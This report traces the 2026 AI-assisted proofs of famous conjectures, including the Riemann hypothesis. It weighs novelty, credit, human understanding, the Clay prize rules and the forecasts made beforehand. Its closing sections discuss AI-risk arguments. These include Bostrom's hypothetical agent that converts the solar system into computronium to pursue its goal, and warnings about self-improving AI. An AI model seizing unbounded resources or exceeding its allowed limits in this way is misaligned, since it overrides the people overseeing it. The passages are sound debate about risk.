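The conjecture must be famous to set the milestone apart, because AI systems now routinely solve ordinary open problems. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) reviewed papers whose authors made substantive use of AI and found 717 entries for named open problems. Of these, 103 were still open and 93 were partly solved, which leaves as many as 521 full solutions.

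Repeatability is the hardest test to apply, because companies publish little about their failures. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) complains that announcements often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help and the cost. He points to a controlled test, the second round of the First Proof project. Working mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they knew but had never posted online, and experts refereed the answers of four AI systems built on public models. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Running the systems cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. This is good evidence that public models can do research mathematics on demand, although mathematicians had already solved all ten problems.

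### How the cases compare

In the table below, "not shown" means that nobody is known to have repeated the success by early December 2026.

| Case | Fame | Novelty | Correctness | AI's share | Understanding | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold, 2025 | Fails | Fails | Loose | Strict | Strict | Strict |
| Erdős Problem 728 | Fails | Loose | Strict | Loose | Strict | Not shown |
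| Unit distance conjecture | Loose | Strict | Loose | Strict | Strict | Loose |
| Two thirds of the zeta zeros | Loose | Strict | Strict | Loose | Strict | Not shown |
| Navier–Stokes problem, with a force | Strict | Strict | Strict | Loose | Loose | Not shown |
| OpenAI's October release | Varies | Varies | Varies | Mostly strict | Varies | Not shown |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Loose | Strict | Strict | Strict | Strict | Not shown |
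| Riemann hypothesis | Strict | Strict | Strict | Loose | Loose | Not shown |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. The unit distance disproof combined known ideas, so someone who requires a new technique would rate it lower for novelty. The verdict on the AI's share in the Aaronson–Ambainis proof relies on Physical Superintelligence's own account, and the company hasn't published its prompts. The two-thirds result is rated "loose" for fame because number theorists had competed over the share of zeros for decades, although the hypothesis stayed open.

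No case passes all six tests on the strict reading, and the unit distance disproof is the only new result that passes them all on the loose reading. OpenAI's model could reproduce it about half the time, and an outsider got a public model to find it with a small hint. But repeatability is better evidence about a system than about a theorem. If that test is dropped, the two-thirds result, the Navier–Stokes solution and the proofs of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis also pass on the loose reading.

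People steered the AI on the most famous of these problems. It worked without steering on the unit distance and Aaronson–Ambainis conjectures, which are famous only in their own fields. To deny that AI has reached the milestone, one therefore has to require both a problem every mathematician knows and a model that nobody steered. OpenAI's October results may meet even that standard, since most came from single prompts and they include a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. But the proof of that version depends on two other new papers, and nobody had confirmed either of them when Leech and colleagues reviewed the release.

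### Scales of autonomy

In February 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) proposed a scale for describing what AI contributes to mathematics. It based the scale on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. False reports about AI-generated mathematics had spread easily because only a few experts can judge the novelty and significance of most new results. A standard label was meant to make such reports harder to spread.

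Cars need only one number, for how much of the driving the car does. The mathematical scale has two ratings, because a model can do something trivial entirely alone. One rating is for the AI's contribution, and the choices are "primarily human", "human–AI collaboration" and "essentially autonomous". The other is for significance:

- Level 0: negligible novelty
- Level 1: minor novelty
- Level 2: publishable research
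- Level 3: a major advance
- Level 4: a landmark breakthrough

The two ratings can change as work on a problem continues. According to Google DeepMind, its model solved Erdős Problem 1051 autonomously, and the solution then helped produce a more general theorem in a research paper. A single label for "Problem 1051" would hide the difference between the model's solution and the later work with people.

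In February, Google DeepMind claimed no results at the top two levels. By the end of the year, each had a plausible candidate. The unit distance disproof would be essentially autonomous at level 3, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be a collaboration at level 4. The Navier–Stokes solution is also at level 4, but its autonomy rating depends on whether moving agents around and passing on their ideas counts as collaboration. The scale leaves out correctness, understanding and the number of failed attempts, which people also argue about.

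Another scale, from *The Agentic Researcher* (March 2026), became outdated within weeks. At its highest level, the AI is a "research associate". The researcher brings a question or an idea and outlines a plan, and the AI works through it and reports back. The researcher still steers along the way, checks the results and decides which are worth publishing. Alpöge's work with Claude fits this description fairly well. The unit distance disproof in May went beyond it, because the model had only the question, with no plan or steering.

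Autonomy can be defined much more strictly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) describes a hypothetical system that would receive only the foundations of mathematics and have to rediscover the rest. It is called MathZero, after AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go from the rules alone. None of the systems behind the 2026 results comes close to this, since they all learned from what mathematicians had written, but no human mathematician would pass the test either. The same paper observed in April that there was no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own, except in narrow domains where discovery is a search through a fixed space. The unit distance disproof provided such a case a month later.

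### "AI proved it" or "a mathematician proved it with AI"

One way to choose between these descriptions is to ask what mathematics people contributed during the search for the proof. By this standard, "AI proved it" fits the unit distance and Aaronson–Ambainis conjectures. People chose the problems, built the systems and later explained the proofs, but according to the companies, they supplied none of the argument. The single-prompt results in the October release are similar.

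It also fits Problem 728 and the two-thirds result. Kevin Barreto's main contribution to Problem 728 was to ask for the version of the question that Erdős had meant. Jarred Sumner kept Claude working in August when it would otherwise have stopped, but none of his three mathematical suggestions worked. He isn't a mathematician, so "a mathematician proved it with AI" would be false. In the olympiad, the models wrote the proofs, but the problem setters already had proofs.

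The Navier–Stokes solution is less clear. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the paper as authored by OpenAI but produced by mathematicians and AI models working together. OpenAI's staff decided which problem should get more agents and when groups of agents should share ideas, but the company says the ideas were the agents' own. If that is accurate, the staff acted more like research directors than co-authors, and "AI proved it" is the better description. That description would be wrong for the related results that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced the day before, because they had taken their approach from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, not from a model.

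For the Riemann hypothesis, "Alpöge and Claude proved it" is more accurate than "A mathematician proved it with AI", which understates Claude's role, or "AI proved it", which leaves out Alpöge. It is also close to how Alpöge describes it. He chose the two ideas to combine and directed Claude to the right setting. Claude then carried the argument into areas he had never mastered and suggested how long the chain of theta lifts should be.

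Some mathematicians object to crediting an AI at all. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) says that credit and responsibility belong only to humans. It says human authors must answer for the correctness of a result and for its citations, and must try to find the sources that an AI system has failed to credit.

The rule about responsibility makes sense, because a model can't correct or retract a paper when someone finds an error a year later. Credit is harder to restrict to humans, because applying the rule to the unit distance conjecture would mean crediting people with an argument that none of them found. *From Solvers to Research* reports that Timothy Gowers has questioned blanket rules of this kind, though he also worries that expertise and mathematical culture may erode.

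*AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) offers a more practical approach by separately crediting three kinds of work: choosing the problems and building and running the system that attempts them; training the model; and digesting the solutions and explaining them to other mathematicians. In the unit distance case, OpenAI's staff chose the problem and trained the model, while Alon, Bloom and their co-authors did much of the explaining. All of them deserve credit for their work without having to claim they found the counterexample.

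### Whether people have to understand the proof

In Tao's analysis, solving a problem has five stages:

- Generation: someone or something finds a proof.
- Verification: others confirm that it is correct.
- Exposition: someone writes it up so that other mathematicians can follow it.
- Digestion: mathematicians absorb the ideas and use them in their own work.
- Canonicalization: the result enters the textbooks in its most natural form, with the right proof and not just the first one.

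A person who finds a proof normally understands it and can explain it, so mathematicians could treat the number of solved problems as a rough measure of overall progress. AI can find and check proofs much faster without speeding up the other stages, such as understanding and explaining them. In August, Tao warned that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay on the Navier–Stokes announcement, treats that result as exactly the case he had foreseen. The Riemann proof fits his warning even better, because it had no readable version on the day of its release.

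Human authors leave traces of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and Tao points out that readers use these to tell where to slow down. Polished writing by an AI system may present routine and hard steps equally smoothly, which can make it easy to read but hard to learn from.

On 20 November, Tao ranked three of that day's results from most to least "digested". The proof that an Euler flow can blow up without an outside force came first because people could read it. The corresponding Navier–Stokes proof came second because its strategy was clear but its text still needed work. The proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis came last because it existed only in Lean. The three problems would be in the opposite order if ranked by fame. Tao expected the Riemann proof to take some time to digest, but noted that there was at least a human author who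 could help. Exposition has since begun with Liu's written proof and Thorne's lecture, though few people can have absorbed the ideas yet.

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) was a protest issued the same day. The association, which wants research to be independent of AI companies, made several objections:

- Nobody could reasonably claim to understand the proof or to be responsible for it.
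- No mathematician could confirm with full certainty that it was correct.
- The hypothesis is valuable because it guided the development of large areas of mathematics, and the new proof doesn't advance understanding in the same way.
- AI companies use such milestones as publicity, and their growing power over science needs democratic oversight.

The objection about certainty lasted only a day, until the Lean and Mathlib communities completed their checks. The objection about responsibility is partly right. Alpöge put his name to the result and promised to explain it, but he admitted he hadn't mastered the mathematics around it. It is too early to judge how much the proof will add to understanding, because mathematicians have had a readable version only since 27 November. The objection about power doesn't depend on any of this, and would be just as serious if the proof were two pages long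 and easy to follow.

The usual reply to the mathematical objections is that a checked proof settles whether a theorem is true, even if nobody understands it. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* quotes the mathematician Yuri Manin's remark that mathematical truth "is not a democratic value". Quanta Magazine predicted on 20 November that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone fully understood it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities accepted it the next day. In practice, theorems that assumed the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions now hold unconditionally, and people can use them without knowing what a theta lift is.

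Mathematicians have always wanted more from a proof than truth. Tao quotes William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that the measure of success is "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly". *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) separates the two aims with a thought experiment about two identical papers, one written without AI and the other generated entirely by it. They prove the same theorem, and a reader can learn the same things from both. They differ in what the author understands and can answer for, and in how mathematicians give credit.

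Human understanding of a proof is therefore a poor test of whether AI has solved a problem. If it were required, the Riemann hypothesis would have been unsolved on 20 November and would gradually become solved as people read Liu's text, even though the proof that Lean accepted stayed the same. Understanding is a better test of how much mathematics has gained from the solution.

Gains in understanding are difficult to reward. The economist Robin Hanson proposed giving status, pay and promotions to people who fill gaps in understanding, even when an AI has already proved the theorems. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* recounts that he withdrew the idea within hours because mathematicians would find it much harder to agree on who had filled a gap than on who had proved a theorem.

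### Alessandro Masullo's human draft

Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft on 20 November, a few hours after Alpöge's announcement. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) described the draft as "all human, with no AI" and wrote that, after months of checking by Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, it was "so far looking good". They had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text and show it to enough experts before announcing it. After Alpöge's announcement, Vakil thought it best to release the draft as it stood, and asked people to check it, formalise it and fill any small gaps.

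Masullo had begun the work twelve years earlier. 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that he and Conrad knew of scattered gaps and wanted another year to deal with them. The draft also covered a somewhat wider family of functions than Alpöge and Claude's proof.

APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026) outlines the argument of the draft, *The Music of the Primes*. The draft starts from John Tate's 1950 doctoral thesis, which expresses the zeta function through integrals, and from André Weil's formula relating a sum over primes to a sum over zeros. In 1998 Alain Connes derived a formula of this type from the geometry of a certain space, but only for finitely many primes at a time. Masullo tried to extend it to all primes at once. He split the calculation prime by prime and argued that all but finitely many primes contribute nothing, which would leave the case Connes had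 worked out.

The unusual step comes at the end, where Masullo chooses a rule for when two functions count as close to each other. Infinite sums of functions require such a rule. Earlier authors used fine rules, under which every zero contributes to the formula wherever it is. Masullo's rule is so coarse that two functions can count as close and still have very different values at a zero far from the critical line. Only zeros inside a narrow vertical strip then contribute, and the strip can be as narrow as one likes. In the draft, this is supposed to rule out zeros to the right of the line, and the symmetry of the zeta function then rules them out on the left.

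Readers using AI models found problems in the draft that day. Vakil said these must be resolved before anyone can accept the proof, according to IANS (2026), an Indian news agency. Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a blog post that draws on Scientific American's reporting, quotes Conrad as saying the manuscript is "undergoing major revision". Experts can't judge whether the method works until the revision is finished. As of early December, no repaired version is known.

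Conrad said that Vakil and Masullo had faced "two unpalatable options": release an unfinished paper, or wait and watch an AI company take the credit. The early release meant that Masullo could not fix the errors in private, but within a few hours he received the kind of criticism that referees often take months to provide.

On the day the draft appeared, Masullo could explain what each part of his argument was for, but the argument had gaps. Alpöge's Lean proof was correct when it appeared, though he couldn't yet fully explain it. If the author's understanding were enough for a solution, Masullo would have had the better claim, yet nobody treats his draft as a proof. An argument must first be correct to count as a solution, whether its author is a person or a machine.

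### What the Clay Mathematics Institute requires

The million-dollar prizes depend on all of these questions, and the institute's rules are slower and stricter than any of the verdicts above. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a text that the directors approved in 2018, sets these conditions:

1. A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute must publish the solution.
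2. At least two years must then pass, during which mathematicians examine it rigorously.
3. The solution must gain general acceptance among mathematicians worldwide. As evidence, the institute may consider independent articles and books, conferences and awards.
4. It must answer the questions in the official description of the problem.

If the institute then decides the solution deserves detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the field, and makes a final decision after the committee reports. The institute does not accept direct submissions, because it assumes that a plausible solution would be "effectively unmissable".

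The requirement to match the official description helps OpenAI, because a flow that blows up under a smooth force is one of the outcomes in Fefferman's text. The requirement of refereed publication is a greater obstacle, especially for the Riemann hypothesis. Lean files and a note on a personal website don't normally meet it. The institute can relax its publication conditions if experts advise that the solution is likely correct, but the two-year wait would still apply. Even if the institute counted the online releases as publications, the earliest possible dates under the present rules would be September 2028 for Navier–Stokes and November 2028 for Riemann.

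The rules give the institute wide discretion over credit. It may give a prize to one person, divide it among several solvers or their heirs, or give none, for instance if it can't decide who deserves it. It must also consider whether a solution depended crucially on ideas that others published earlier, and it may include those people in the award, which could matter to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The rules don't mention AI systems. Alpöge is an obvious candidate for the Riemann prize, although a published version might have other authors too. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper lists a company as its author, so it is unclear who would receive the money.

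The Clay Mathematics Institute has said little about how it will handle this. In a statement of 10 September, it acknowledged the excitement over Navier–Stokes and hoped that new human understanding would follow. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, calls the announcement of a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis "a moment of enormous historic significance". The update raises no doubt about the Lean checks, but predicts that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous.

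The institute acknowledges that it wrote the rules when formal verification was far less developed. But it maintains that their principles still hold, including the need for both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding." It also defends the slow pace of its evaluation. So the prize still requires human understanding, and verification in Lean alone won't be enough. Whether a proof found with AI can win at all is still open. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC, "The conversations are ongoing. We haven't decided" (quoted in Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

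## What was forecast, and what the milestone says about AI

Few people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, even after AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. About a month before Alpöge's announcement, Terence Tao suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Some people had long thought such a proof would be a sign that AI was becoming dangerous, so its early arrival raised the question of what else these systems might soon do.

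### What experts expected

Early surveys are of limited help. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) includes a 2019 question asking machine-learning researchers when AI would prove mathematical theorems. Only two people in one group answered it. One thought there was an even chance of this happening within three and a half years, and the other within 40 years.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a much larger panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In August and September 2025, FRI asked the panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by certain dates. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts, 1,022 members of the public and 58 superforecasters (people who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments). The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Experts disagreed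 widely. For 2030, a quarter gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

Forecasters who gave low figures pointed out that only one of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years. They argued that olympiad problems need only known techniques, and many thought language models would never have the deep new ideas required. One expert cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. Those who gave high figures replied that mathematics has a clear structure and that proofs can be checked. Most of them expected improved language models to be enough, especially with human collaborators and tools such as Lean. The sceptics had a point about the olympiad but were wrong that language models would never have the ideas required.

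The forecasts also depended on the question's rules. For a solution to count, the Clay Mathematics Institute had to recognise it, and five specialists had to agree that AI's part "likely could not have been produced without the AI". In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave 2027 only a 2% chance because of Clay's two-year wait. He will almost certainly be right, because Clay can't recognise the Navier–Stokes solution before September 2028. A forecaster could therefore do well on this question by reading the prize rules, without predicting AI progress correctly.

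Mayland gave a probability of 40% for 2030, twice the median. His main reason was that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI, rather than Google DeepMind, solved it about two months after that period ended.

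### The weeks before the proof

Häggström (2026) notes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the central estimate for the Riemann hypothesis on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, was still 2035 days before the announcement. In July it had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz cautions that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still well after 2026.

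Williams reports that prediction markets gave low odds too. In LEAP's thirteenth wave, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. They were presumably judging whether someone would find a proof, since Clay's recognition within the year was practically impossible. Events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen, so the forecast wasn't necessarily bad.

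A forecast by Claude that Mowshowitz reproduces is harder to defend. Claude put the chance of a proof within about 40 days at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". It later wrote that its biggest error was failing to consider that someone might be asking because the proof already existed.

Mathematicians had better reasons for caution. James Maynard had seen no way to get from the August result to the hypothesis itself. Alpöge started from an argument that OpenAI published on 6 October, and outsiders could hardly have known it would lead to a proof within six weeks.

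After the proof, according to a report Mowshowitz quotes, traders put the chance of someone settling P versus NP before 2028 at over 50%, up from 5% a week earlier. He considers this an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low. The Riemann proof offers no obvious way around the known barriers to proving P ≠ NP. The jump mainly shows that the traders had little confidence in their earlier price.

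### Forecasters who were right

The forecasters who came closest mostly relied on trends in AI or on what its developers were saying, and gave less weight to how long the problems had gone unsolved.

In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy noted that computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they should overtake people at proving theorems by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) says that listeners took the forecast for a joke because it rested on two data points, but that it now looks conservative.

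A year earlier, the blogger Scott Alexander had written about GPT-2, a language model that couldn't reliably count past five. He predicted that a very similar program with a thousand times more data and computing power would learn to do sums, then imagined giving a vastly larger one the statement P ≠ NP. He gave no date, but he identified scale as the factor to watch. Häggström calls the passage prescient.

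In the May 2026 companion paper to the unit distance disproof by Alon and colleagues, Timothy Gowers bet that progress was not about to level off and that AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than expected. He thought AI could remain limited to proofs that an expert could find with few hints only if it searched through possible hints much less efficiently than people do, and he saw no reason to expect that.

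Jacob Tsimerman went further in a July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians. He predicted that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing new conjectures and insightful definitions (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). The results since then are mostly proofs and counterexamples, so they support only part of his prediction.

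In September, Palazzolo drew on news from inside OpenAI to report in *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem* that a further solution was near. As with Hassabis's statement, another problem was solved, but by someone at a different company. Such statements call for caution, because OpenAI's claim about the Erdős problems in October 2025 was wrong.

Some crowd forecasts also did well, depending on the question. In January 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* was 58%, counting solutions with or without AI. That November, users answering isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) put the chance at 38%. But in June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes announcement, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the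 undecidability* (2024) was December 2035. Only 17 people had answered, and the question also required publication in a peer-reviewed journal.

With so many forecasts on record, some were bound to look good by chance, so Szegedy's two data points support his method less than his success suggests.

### The proof as a warning sign

The Riemann hypothesis appeared in arguments about dangerous AI long before anyone proved it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI agent that is asked to prove the hypothesis and turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, to get as much computing power as possible. The danger comes from pursuing a goal without any limit on resources, and any sufficiently hard problem would have served as the example. Alpöge and Claude's proof therefore neither confirms nor refutes Bostrom's argument.

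Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, instead uses the hypothesis as a measure of ability. Soon after the announcement, he called it "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% enriched, so the product isn't immediately deadly, but the same production line might reach that level.

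He argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitively test, including making better AI. He also points out that AI's earlier successes could have been limited to famous problems that happened to suit it. That explanation is weaker here because people had named this problem in advance.

One of them was Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who later helped check the proof. In 2024 he said that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet", and that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of our problems. Häggström, also a mathematician, agrees. He argues that AI research requires many of the same abilities as mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and that AI has advanced greatly in all three over the past year. He fears that AI systems could begin improving themselves within months.

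One reply is that the hypothesis must have been easier than everyone thought. Nate Soares, another prominent commentator on AI risk, accepted this but said that finding radically more efficient AI algorithms might then be "easier than expected" too.

A test named in advance can't be chosen to fit the result, but it may still be a poor test. In 1958, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would become chess champion and that one would prove an "important new mathematical theorem". When Deep Blue became the chess champion, it could only play chess. Claude is far more general than Deep Blue. However, the warning was about an AI that could prove the hypothesis, and in November an expert chose the main ideas and steered the model for weeks.

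### The argument from checkable tasks

The mathematician Kit Yates sees the proof as the moment AI overtook humans in arguably their most difficult mental work. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Yates compares it to "Move 37", the startling move Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. But the hardest work for people isn't necessarily the hardest for machines. Williams suggests that AI models might solve the toughest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast.

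The reason would be that a machine can check a proof. An agent can retry until Lean accepts its work. Checking also helps in training, because a developer can give a model many problems, have a program mark the answers, and strengthen the reasoning that led to the correct ones. No program can mark a wedding plan as reliably. This explanation predates the milestone, since the more optimistic LEAP experts cited checkability in 2025 as a reason to expect success.

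But a proof that can be checked isn't necessarily easy to find. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, use results about the limits of computation to argue that discovering proofs is inherently difficult. The successes of 2026 are compatible with this, because such limits, like Turing's, don't imply that any particular conjecture is too hard for AI to prove.

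Several events of 2026 suggest that AI is weaker where no program can check the result. NVIDIA's models gave full marks to flawed olympiad proofs written in prose. One forecaster's milestones for the year included a paper good enough for a top journal, and the forecaster found that milestone hard to grade. *Hurtling through 2026* explains that agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with formally checked proofs, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write such a paper.

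Claude's prose version of the Riemann proof is an extreme case. It is about 60,000 pages long, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. That is about 100 times as long as the version Liu wrote. Alpöge later admitted that the stated length of more than 250,000 pages was a joke.

Other results point the opposite way, because research mathematics already involves some of the judgement that open-ended work requires. A checker can verify a finished proof, but it can't identify which unfinished idea is worth more work. OpenAI's model abandoned several approaches to the unit distance problem before it settled on number fields, and nobody had a formal version of its argument. Claude proposed the length of the chain of theta lifts long before there was a complete proof to check.

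The wedding example also doesn't address Yudkowsky's main point, which is only about tasks that can be tested. A rebuttal would have to show that AI research isn't testable enough. Parts of it clearly are testable, because a program can measure whether new code runs faster or a new model scores higher. But large experiments take much longer than checking a proof, and a higher score may not mean a more useful model. Williams thinks proving the hypothesis resembles the mathematical work of improving AI models, but concludes that nobody knows whether the breakthrough will speed up that work.

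### Whether the proof is good news for safety

Josh Snider accepts that AI will soon make similar leaps in AI research, but denies that this makes disaster more likely. In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (2026), Snider argues it is fortunate that superhuman research ability has arrived before AI can act independently across the wider world. Claude worked hard on a task its user couldn't have done alone, and didn't give up or cheat. Snider hopes similar models can now work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.

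His evidence for good behaviour is thin, since it comes mostly from one project with no reported trouble. He also relies partly on security procedures to stop a model that tries to break into other people's computers. One commenter questioned the distinction between research and acting in the world. Another objected that alignment may be far harder than the Riemann hypothesis, or may have no lasting solution, in which case the same models would speed up AI development without making it safe.

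Snider's hope also depends on mathematical skill carrying over to a subject with no equivalent of Lean. A program can't certify that a model has good intentions, partly because nobody has stated precisely what it would have to check. In September 2026, Tsimerman announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, a non-profit with Gowers and Ravi Vakil among its advisers. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, the institute's founding premise is that there is no rigorous account, even in theory, of what it would mean for a powerful AI system to be safe.
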